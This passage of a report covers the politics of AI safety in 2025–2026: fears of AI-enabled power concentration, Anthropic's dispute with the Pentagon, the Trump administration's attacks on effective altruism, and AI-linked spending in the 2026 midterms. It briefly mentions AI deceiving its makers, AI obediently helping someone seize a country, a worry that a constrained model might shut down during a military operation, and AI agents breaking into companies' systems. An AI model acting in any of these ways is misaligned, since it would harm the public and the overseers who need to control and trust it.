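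His broader point, which doesn't depend on the map, is that researchers can write thousands of pages on how a machine might deceive its makers and still know very little about how officials behave in a crisis or why some armies refuse to fire on crowds.

### Why the work came late

The fear is at least as old as OpenAI. Musk and the other founders started the company partly because they worried that DeepMind could create an AI dictatorship, and its 2018 charter promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But starting a rival company did not help anyone understand how such a dictatorship might arise or how to prevent one.

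Trust in familiar people may be part of the explanation. Karnofsky had friends at OpenAI and the head of RAND had former colleagues in Biden's White House, and people seldom plan against a coup by their friends. Ngo said that the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023 did the most to shake him out of complacency, followed by Musk's purchase of Twitter. Although this is only one person's account, it fits this explanation.

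Yudkowsky and his colleagues never trusted the companies, so trust can't explain why they neglected the subject, but their threat model can. They expected whoever built a superintelligence to lose control of it, so they had little reason to ask who might use one to seize power. Coups by people become a separate problem only if developers might succeed in making AI obedient. One reader of Forethought's study joked that alignment would seem to be working if an AI conquered a country and handed it to the person who asked. The possibility of obedient AI became easier to take seriously as chatbots got better at following instructions.

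Interest in concentrated power predates the change of government in January 2025, though the new government probably gave the subject a larger audience. Howard and Buterin made their arguments while Biden was president, and the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million in 2024 for projects on AI-driven concentration of power. The concern may still be partly political. Forethought published its study three months after Trump took office, and a left-liberal who was comfortable with Biden's officials receiving secret reports on AI models might feel differently about Trump's. A better test of whether the concern is partisan will be whether effective altruists still worry about coups under the next Democratic president.

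Of the three explanations, the threat model probably accounts for most of the delay, since it applied even to libertarians who disliked both the companies and the government. Trust explains more of the delay among the people who funded and joined those companies. Many of them thought alignment was achievable, so they had less excuse for ignoring who would control the AI.

### Company rules and funders in 2026

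By 2026 some of these ideas had entered company policy. Under the constitution that Anthropic published that January, its Claude models should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reason given, which is close to Forethought's, is that AI that replaces soldiers and officials should be able to refuse as they could. Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But the constitution doesn't fully apply to some models that Anthropic trains for specialised uses, and outsiders can't easily check how well any model has learned it.

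Critics object that the company still writes the rules. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, cited a dispute in which researchers accused Anthropic of altering a model's behaviour without telling users. Anthropic reversed course, but Konwinski thought the real problem was that it had assumed the decision was its to make. He wrote that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he called many of the companies' leaders thoughtful.

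Exclusive access has become harder to avoid. OpenAI and Anthropic both have internal models that many of their employees consider too dangerous to release. Withholding such a model protects the public from criminals who would misuse it, but it also gives only a few staff and executives access to the strongest AI.

Funders disagree about the remedy. The Future of Life Institute, which received its largest donation from Buterin in 2021, opposes concentrated power but also wants a ban on superintelligence that governments would have to enforce. Konwinski, who co-founded the software company Databricks, has pledged $100 million to an institute that supports open AI research.

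## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

In September 2026, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism by name, calling it the ideology behind the warnings about AI. By then the administration had been fighting with Anthropic for almost a year, first over state laws and then over how the military could use the company's models. The officials and their allies are mostly right about who funded and staffed the AI safety field, but they have not shown that anyone directs it, or that its members' opinions on other subjects explain the AI policies they support.

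### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI on X as a "real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI czar, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means getting regulators to serve a company's or industry's interests. On this theory, Anthropic was frightening legislators into passing rules that a large company could afford to follow but a new competitor could not.

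Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Dario Amodei published a longer reply. It didn't name Sacks, but Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that his post had prompted it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had praised Trump's AI plan and had opposed only one provision of his tax and spending bill, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. He preferred a single federal standard but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He added that California's SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption.

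The exemption is a good answer to the claim about start-ups but a weaker one to the suspicion that Anthropic wanted rules that matched its existing practices, since a company that already publishes a safety plan loses little when the law requires one. But Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's part in the state laws. Other groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic had cautiously supported the stricter SB 1047 after getting it weakened.

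In November Sacks extended the accusation from one company to a movement, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for by effective altruist billionaires, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium. She traced much of their money to a small group of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, who she said had together spent more than $1 billion on existential risk from AI.

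Sacks claimed that this money had changed opinion, and cited polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The gap between the two countries doesn't show that the money caused it. Sacks would have needed to show that Americans were much more optimistic before the donors started spending.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and lost jobs, which were not what the billionaires talked about. This was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now. The following September, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. These respondents could still have got the idea from the heads of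 AI companies or from the news, without donors' help.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year, $200 million agreement, and the company's Claude models were soon widely used for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

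In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said mass surveillance was incompatible with democracy even where it was legal. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life. He did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence, but he said current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person involved.

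The Pentagon threatened to stop using Claude, to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove the safeguards. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. The next day Trump posted that Anthropic's "selfishness" was putting American lives at risk, as quoted in a transcript from The Singju Post. He and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, blacklisted the company hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. When asked what he would tell Trump, Amodei said that "we are patriotic Americans" and that the two limits defended American values, according to Fortune (2026).

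Hegseth labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company had to challenge the designations in two courts, which ruled differently. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, writing that invoking national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that she also found the Pentagon's behaviour inconsistent with real fear of sabotage, because it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation. A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation.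 Anthropic said it might ask the full court to reconsider.

The government's best argument is that it, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a government that fights badly or unjustly but can't remove a supplier's chief executive. After an earlier ruling in April, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said the military needed "full access" to any Anthropic model in its sensitive systems (NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). The argument is a good reason to hire another supplier, which Amodei accepted the Pentagon was free to do. It is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing any business with Anthropic. Lin blocked that order and Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

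The politics of Anthropic's staff can't explain why the relationship broke down. Trump's Pentagon signed the 2025 agreement, and Amodei says the company's contracts had never included the two disputed uses. The Pentagon later changed its terms, and Anthropic seems to have kept its position. People with different politics can also share that position, since libertarians and left-liberals both dislike domestic surveillance, and the pope objects to machines that decide whom to kill.

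### Export controls on Claude

The Trump administration imposed export limits on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the limits on 30 June 2026 after reviewing national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

Some conservatives blamed Anthropic for its own trouble. In the *Washington Examiner* opinion piece *How Anthropic's 'destroy the world' doomerism backfired on America*, Decker (2026) argued that the company's aggressive lobbying for regulation and export controls had triggered heavy-handed restrictions. Repeatedly warning officials about powerful AI could predictably lead them to treat Anthropic's products as dangerous. But the export controls it had campaigned for were mainly on chips bound for China, not on American models.

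The limits may have had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. The Commerce Department lifted them after working with Anthropic, while the company was suing another part of the government. Different officials were also gaining influence over AI policy. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Sacks was stepping back from daily work and listed Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, among the people now in charge.

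### Investigations of the movement's money

Meanwhile, conservative journalists and advocacy groups were investigating who funded AI safety, including the parts of it that looked conservative. The May letter in which Steve Bannon and other Trump allies called for government approval of powerful models came from Humans First, a group led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reported that the group had grown out of a Center for AI Safety project, with early money from Open Philanthropy.

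In March, Humans First brought together Bannon's associate Joe Allen and an organiser from the anti-Trump Sunrise Movement in a New York church hall. A month later it rebranded itself under Kremer as a group of grassroots conservatives. One right-wing publisher accused it of repackaging the same product. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given the Center for AI Safety any money for several years, that Humans First was independent before she joined, and that she had never heard of him. Both accounts could be true, since effective altruist money helped to start the group and Kremer may sincerely hold the views she expresses, which are mostly about children and chatbots.

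The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years. That is nearly six times Weiss-Blatt's figure, which covers work on existential risk from AI. The Bull Moose Project also counted left-of-centre political causes and nonprofit grantmaking, so its total is a poor guide to spending on AI. The group also claimed that the movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover" while its staff, donors and agenda remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

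In September, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warned about AI. The next day, *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026) called these organisations a "clan" whose members shared friends, financial interests and ideology, and said their independence was "entirely made up". Strom also pointed out that Bankman-Fried had lobbied for regulation of cryptocurrency before his fraud conviction, much as AI executives were now lobbying for regulation of AI.

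### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The administration's campaign began within days of Amodei's call for a slowdown. On Monday 14 September Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". That week a Pentagon account on X posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

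Officials justified the campaign by arguing that the safety movement's policies would slow American companies and let Chinese ones overtake them. Forlini added that officials also feared a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI shares had been holding up. Anthropic had argued since 2025 that the real danger to America's lead was selling advanced chips to China, but the administration had agreed to sell China better ones. Amodei wrote in February that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

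The following week, a memo by a Trump political adviser circulated inside the White House, though the adviser did not work there. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy, which they describe in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". He named Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, and called their ties to it "the Anthropic knot". He also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but did not directly link any of them to Amodei.

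Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and focus on safety. Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting with the president, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird". This suggests that personal and cultural dislike contributed to the campaign, alongside the disagreement about China.

Effective altruism also has critics on the left. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued in the *New Republic* article *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. A Democratic donor invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

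### What the opponents have and have not shown

| Opponents' claim | What is accurate | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| A few donors pay for the warnings about AI | A small circle of donors funded many of the groups | That the donors tell the groups what to say |
| Anthropic belongs to effective altruism | Many early staff and investors had ties to it | That anyone in the movement directs Anthropic |
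| Effective altruists are left-wing | About 70% of survey respondents are | That this determines their views on AI |
| They want open borders and think gender is a social construct | Some do | That most do, or that it affects AI policy |

Press accounts, including Forlini's, used the 70% figure to explain why the movement was a convenient target. The figure is accurate for the people who chose to answer the 2024 EA Survey, but alignment researchers seem to be less left-wing. Opponents on social media preferred to quote individual members on borders and gender. They had some basis for generalising about borders, at least for rationalists, who mostly favour open immigration. But people who want open borders don't necessarily want AI regulation, and some libertarians want none at all.

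The memo's line about foreigners distorts effective altruists' belief that foreigners deserve as much concern as citizens, not more. An official could reasonably worry that someone with this outlook would care less about whether America stays ahead. Yet Anthropic, the memo's main target, has repeatedly asked for policies to extend America's lead.

Nobody has produced evidence that the network is centrally directed. Weiss-Blatt describes it as "top down", but her map documents hundreds of separate organisations that use similar language. Adelstein called the reality "more fragmented and less sinister", and the field's public quarrels, such as the one over Anthropic's leaked bill, support his view. Still, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation has declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, which partly supports the complaint that the field's money leans left.

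Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" and believed technology had greatly improved human life. Adelstein thought the donors were irrelevant, since some rich people believing in a risk doesn't disprove it. This is right about the risk, but it doesn't answer the separate complaint that a few unelected people have too much influence over public policy. That complaint resembles some effective altruists' own worries about concentrated power.

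Anthropic's leaders kept their distance from the movement. Daniela Amodei had told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps to write Claude's constitution, said effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has also said he isn't a member. Their opponents find this hard to believe because Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, ran Open Philanthropy. A marriage, a common donor and a shared fear of AI don't prove that Anthropic's leaders hold the movement's philosophy, but these connections exist whether or not they accept the label. The memo overstates the connections by placing Amodei at the movement's foundation. Its founders were the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

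### Public opinion and Trump's later statements

Forlini, citing the Politico poll, wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The 63% in that poll is a single measurement, so it can't show a rise by itself. Nine months earlier, Axios' *Trump bets party, presidency on AI* (2025) had already described "poll after poll" finding widespread concern, especially among the young and people nervous about their jobs.

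Even a clear rise in concern would not prove that the campaign had failed, because concern might have risen further without it. The executives' calls for a slowdown, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the news of AI agents breaking into companies' systems could all have frightened people more than a slogan reassured them.

The campaign may also have had a narrower aim than calming the whole country. Forlini thought it was meant to discredit worries about AI before they could turn into laws. Persuading Republicans that AI safety is a Democratic cause might be enough to do that. For example, if concern rose by 12 points among Democrats and fell by four among an equal number of Republicans, average concern would rise by four points, but the issue would become much more partisan. Testing this would take polls from before and after September, broken down by party and preferably including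 a question about a specific law.

The Innovation Council, an ally of the campaign, planned to spend $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda during the midterms, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich set up the group, which accused Amodei on X of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly". Sacks had made the same charge a year earlier, but without the comparison to Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster.

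Trump's own statements softened in the autumn. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while saying that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

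The task force and the guardrails seem consistent with Trump's earlier position rather than a retreat under public pressure. He told reporters on 13 September that there could be guardrails, the day before he called the danger a hoax. His order on frontier models, which is voluntary for companies, also fits what he said in November. He could accept voluntary safeguards, oppose binding ones and keep attacking effective altruists without changing his policy.

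## Party money in the 2026 midterm elections

Public First, an AI safety network, spent money to elect candidates from both parties in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, while Trump's allies were telling Republicans that AI safety was a Democratic cause. The Democrats it backed won, and most of the Republicans lost. AI safety therefore has more supporters among Democrats than among Republicans in the new Congress, but the national swing explains this better than the donors' politics do.

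### Bankman-Fried and Flynn in 2022

The network had a discouraging precedent from 2022, when a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running for Congress in Oregon. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Flynn had never held office, and few voters in the district knew him. His rivals attacked the outside money, and Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the Democratic primary with about twice as many votes as Flynn.

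Bankman-Fried publicly gave about $40 million that year, mostly to Democrats. After FTX collapsed, he said he had given Republicans about as much, but secretly, because he thought reporters would be outraged. If so, he was backing both parties too, but the public records made him look like a Democratic donor.

### Public First's committees and donors

Public First openly backed both parties. Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the $15 million conservative project, is at its centre. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) links the nonprofit to three super PACs. Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and the third is bipartisan. Separate committees let donors help only one party, and a Republican candidate doesn't have to explain why the same committee is also helping Democrats.

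*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred it from spending the money on elections. The restriction matters less than it seems to, because the nonprofit can spend the $40 million on lobbying and other work and save its other donors' money for elections. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs, and some Anthropic researchers also gave.

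The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic's and OpenAI's donations as parts of one effort by a rich industry to choose its own regulators. The watchdog group counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors before the midterms. Public First's main donor has a stake in the rules, as its opponents' donors do. But the two sides wanted very different laws, so a combined total obscures most of their disagreement.

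### Leading the Future

The opposing network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). It too has an arm for each party: Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

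Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that had spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections to punish critics and reward allies in both parties. A network like this can tell each party's voters what they want to hear. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. In Texas, where American Mission was supporting the Republican Chris Gober, an advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*).

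Public First also said little about its purpose. Curi (2026) reported in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks had spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races, but that their advertisements largely avoided AI. Because the advertisements rarely told voters what their sponsors wanted on AI, neither network can treat votes for its candidates as support for its AI policies.

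### The New York primary

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. An early advertisement against him warned that laws like it would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WYSU (2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sataua reported that total outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary of the year.

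Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had kept Bores, who wrote a law it disliked, out of Congress, but it gained little on policy because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First had outspent its opponent by nearly two to one, and Bores might have finished further behind without its money.

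Both networks then became more cautious. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. By then Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in cash. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI. A network that mainly wants grateful allies in Congress also has little reason to enter close races, because safe candidates are much more likely to win.

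### The November results

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, according to Gage, who used a tracker run by the news site Transformer. Industry-friendly groups spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million. The total is provisional because the committees' next reports were due on 3 December. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White 2026) gives a higher figure, $79 million across 68 seats, probably because White counted a different set of committees.

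White found that $50.2 million of her total had helped Democrats and $28.8 million had helped Republicans. This split makes AI money look more Democratic than it was. It presumably counts money spent for or against Bores as helping Democrats, since a Democrat was certain to win the Democratic primary in Manhattan. Without the roughly $23 million that the two networks spent on him, about $27 million helped Democrats, slightly less than the Republican total.

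The table lists the general-election candidates Gage names for each network.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, won | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate) |
| Public First, lost | None | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Alex Mealer (Texas 9th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th) |
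| Leading the Future, won | Jared Moskowitz (Florida 25th) | None named |
| Leading the Future, lost | None | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |

Democrats won 11 of these 12 races. The exception was Nebraska, where Ricketts's main challenger was an independent. Someone who knew each candidate's party could have predicted nearly all the results without knowing about either network.

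Leading the Future also backed the winners of several safe seats. It spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sataua put the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, including money from a super PAC that promotes data centres. Graham lost by 4.4 points in a state that Republicans usually win easily.

In Florida's 25th District, the safety network backed the Republican, Singer, and the industry network backed the Democrat, Moskowitz. Public First spent about $857,000 on Singer, more than three times what Leading the Future spent on Moskowitz, and Singer lost by five points.

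### Why win rates don't measure the money's effect

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) called this the party's best result since Watergate by some measures, and thought AI had not decided most people's votes. In a year that favored Democrats so strongly, a candidate could win or lose regardless of how effective the advertising was.

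White (2026) reported in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First spent $960,000 on Marques in the primary, and that the state had redrawn the district to favour Republicans. He must have looked like a promising investment in the spring, but conditions had changed a lot by the election, and the sitting Democrat, Shomari Figures, beat him.

Political groups can raise their win rates by backing candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake's spokesman claimed success in about 92% of its 2026 races. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that the group won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only ten of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future did something similar in Texas in March, spending $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on another Republican, Jessica Steinmann. Both won their primaries outright, and Transformer's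 *What the first AI elections tell us* concluded that neither race was ever close.

A fairer measure would be how much better each candidate did than expected. If a Republican would have lost by three points without help and lost by two with it, the advertising worked, although the race counts as a defeat in the network's record. Researchers could estimate this effect by comparing candidates who received AI money with similar candidates in similar districts who did not, but they would have to account for networks choosing candidates who were doing well in private polls. The comparison would be much more reliable if a network chose at random which of several similar districts got its advertisements, but few donors would want to choose that way in an important race.

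Election results also don't measure any effect on sitting legislators. A network that defeats one author of an AI law may discourage others from writing one, even if the winner holds much the same views. Bores's supporters feared this. The threat is probably weaker after November, since by Gage's count Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it chose. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

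### The groups that ran against AI money

Gage separates AI safety donors from "AI populists", who think the main problem is who controls AI. Two populist groups spent on the midterms. Guardrails Alliance drew on AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together had leaders from Democratic politics, including Rob Flaherty, who had worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

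Public First took AI-industry money and rarely mentioned AI. The populists made AI a campaign issue and wanted candidates to be ashamed of such money. Guardrails Alliance told reporters that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". Achieving that would hurt Public First's candidates as well as Leading the Future's, if voters learned where the candidates' support came from.

The two kinds of group overlap somewhat. AI employees gave to both, and some populists want the same policies as the most worried people in AI safety. Guardrails Alliance backed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who won the Senate race in Michigan. Curi reported that he wanted a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, but that his campaign tied AI to jobs and the cost of living.

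All ten candidates the two populist groups opposed lost. The groups' combined record is 11 defeats for 11 targets because both targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, most of them in races that a strong Democratic year made winnable for Democrats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles. A swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, so it is better evidence for the populists' approach than the other nine. But it is only one race, and Guardrails Alliance may have chosen him because he was already vulnerable.

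Polls differ widely on how much voters cared about AI and data centres. In one, 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a New York Times/Siena poll cited in *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), fewer than 0.5% named either as their most important issue. The gap is largely because people can call many issues a major factor but can name only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) acknowledged in *AISN #85*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that more voters cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran.

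Voters were clearest about data centres, opposing them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having an opinion on testing frontier models. The votes may still slow AI development by making computing power harder to build, which some people in the field would welcome.

### Individual donations and Tom Brown

An individual may give a campaign up to $3,500 for a primary and another $3,500 for a general election. These gifts are small beside a super PAC's budget, but the candidate decides how to spend them. Anthropic's employees gave $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Wiener, the author of SB 1047, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Given the legal limit, at least 27 employees must have donated to Bores. Together they gave him about an eightieth of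 what Public First spent on him.

Effective altruists and rationalists had encouraged such gifts. When Bores entered the race, Neyman urged AI safety donors to support him, and later estimated that giving to the campaign was about 25 times better than giving to a standard AI safety charity. The estimate depends on Neyman's own judgement of how much one member of Congress could do and how much the money would improve Bores's chances.

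These donors may have chosen Bores and Wiener because they were Democrats or because both had written important AI safety laws. The two explanations are hard to separate because Democrats control the legislatures of New York and California, so a Republican would have had little chance of passing such a law there. Gifts to Republicans with strong records on AI would be better evidence that donors were motivated by AI policy, and Public First made such gifts more readily than the known individual donors did.

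Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, is something of an exception. *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) found that he gave $35 to Bernie Sanders in 2016, $250 to a Democrat in Virginia in 2021 and $2,900 to Flynn in 2022. His wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026 and made more than half a dozen maximum donations that month. Brown also began giving to Republican causes, and the couple reportedly described themselves in private as allies of the party.

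Shultz calls this a conveniently timed rebrand, and the timing supports him. Anthropic had sued the Pentagon in March and was trying to repair its relations with the White House. Brown became one of its main contacts there. He may also have changed his mind about politics since 2022, but his donations don't show whether he did.

Donation records don't reliably show what people believe when giving has consequences for their career or company. In the comments on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), effective altruists discussed whether giving to a Democrat would bar them from jobs in the Trump administration. One commenter thought most people overestimated their chances of getting such a job. If others didn't donate for this reason, the records understate how many people in the field support Democrats. Brown's case suggests that the records may also overstate sincere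 support for Republicans.

The counts also have gaps. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker matches individual donors to AI companies by the employer they name, so it would probably leave Valentine's donations out of Anthropic's total.

### Whether the field is now tied to Democrats

The left-liberal politics of people in the field don't easily explain Public First's choices. A network that mainly wanted Democrats to win would be unlikely to spend $857,000 trying to unseat a Democratic congressman in Florida, or to help Marques into a race against another in Alabama. If the same candidates had run in a good year for Republicans, Public First might now have several new Republican allies and fewer Democratic ones.

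The populists may do more than Public First to make AI regulation look like a Democratic cause. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, found that AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. A Republican who faced those advertisements may not care that another group, with different donors, was supporting Republicans. Transformer's tracker labels both kinds of group "pro-safety".

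The parties in Congress have also moved apart on data centres. On Newsweek's five-point scale, where five means strong support for the industry, Republicans averaged 3.64 on that subject and Democrats 1.97. Effective altruists had little influence on those scores, as most of them had worried about other issues.

For the next two years the field will have a practical reason to work mainly with Democrats, who will run the committees that write AI bills. It had the same reason to work with Biden's White House in 2023. Hashim thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But on the morning after the election he expected Democrats to hold at most about 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so a federal AI law will probably need some Republican votes in the Senate even if Trump supports it. If he vetoes it, an override would take two-thirds of both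 chambers, which would probably require many more Republican votes in each.

Democrats don't have a common position to offer the field either. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the party to divide, because many different kinds of Democrats won who agree on little about AI. Some will want to stop data centres, some to protect jobs and some to keep the industry's investment. Supporters of rules on catastrophic risk will have to compete with all of them for attention.

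Public First must decide whether to keep funding Republicans after four of the five in the table lost. Dropping them would save money but make it much harder to answer the charge that AI safety is a Democratic cause. Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million, has said it is committed to several election cycles and is already looking ahead to 2028.
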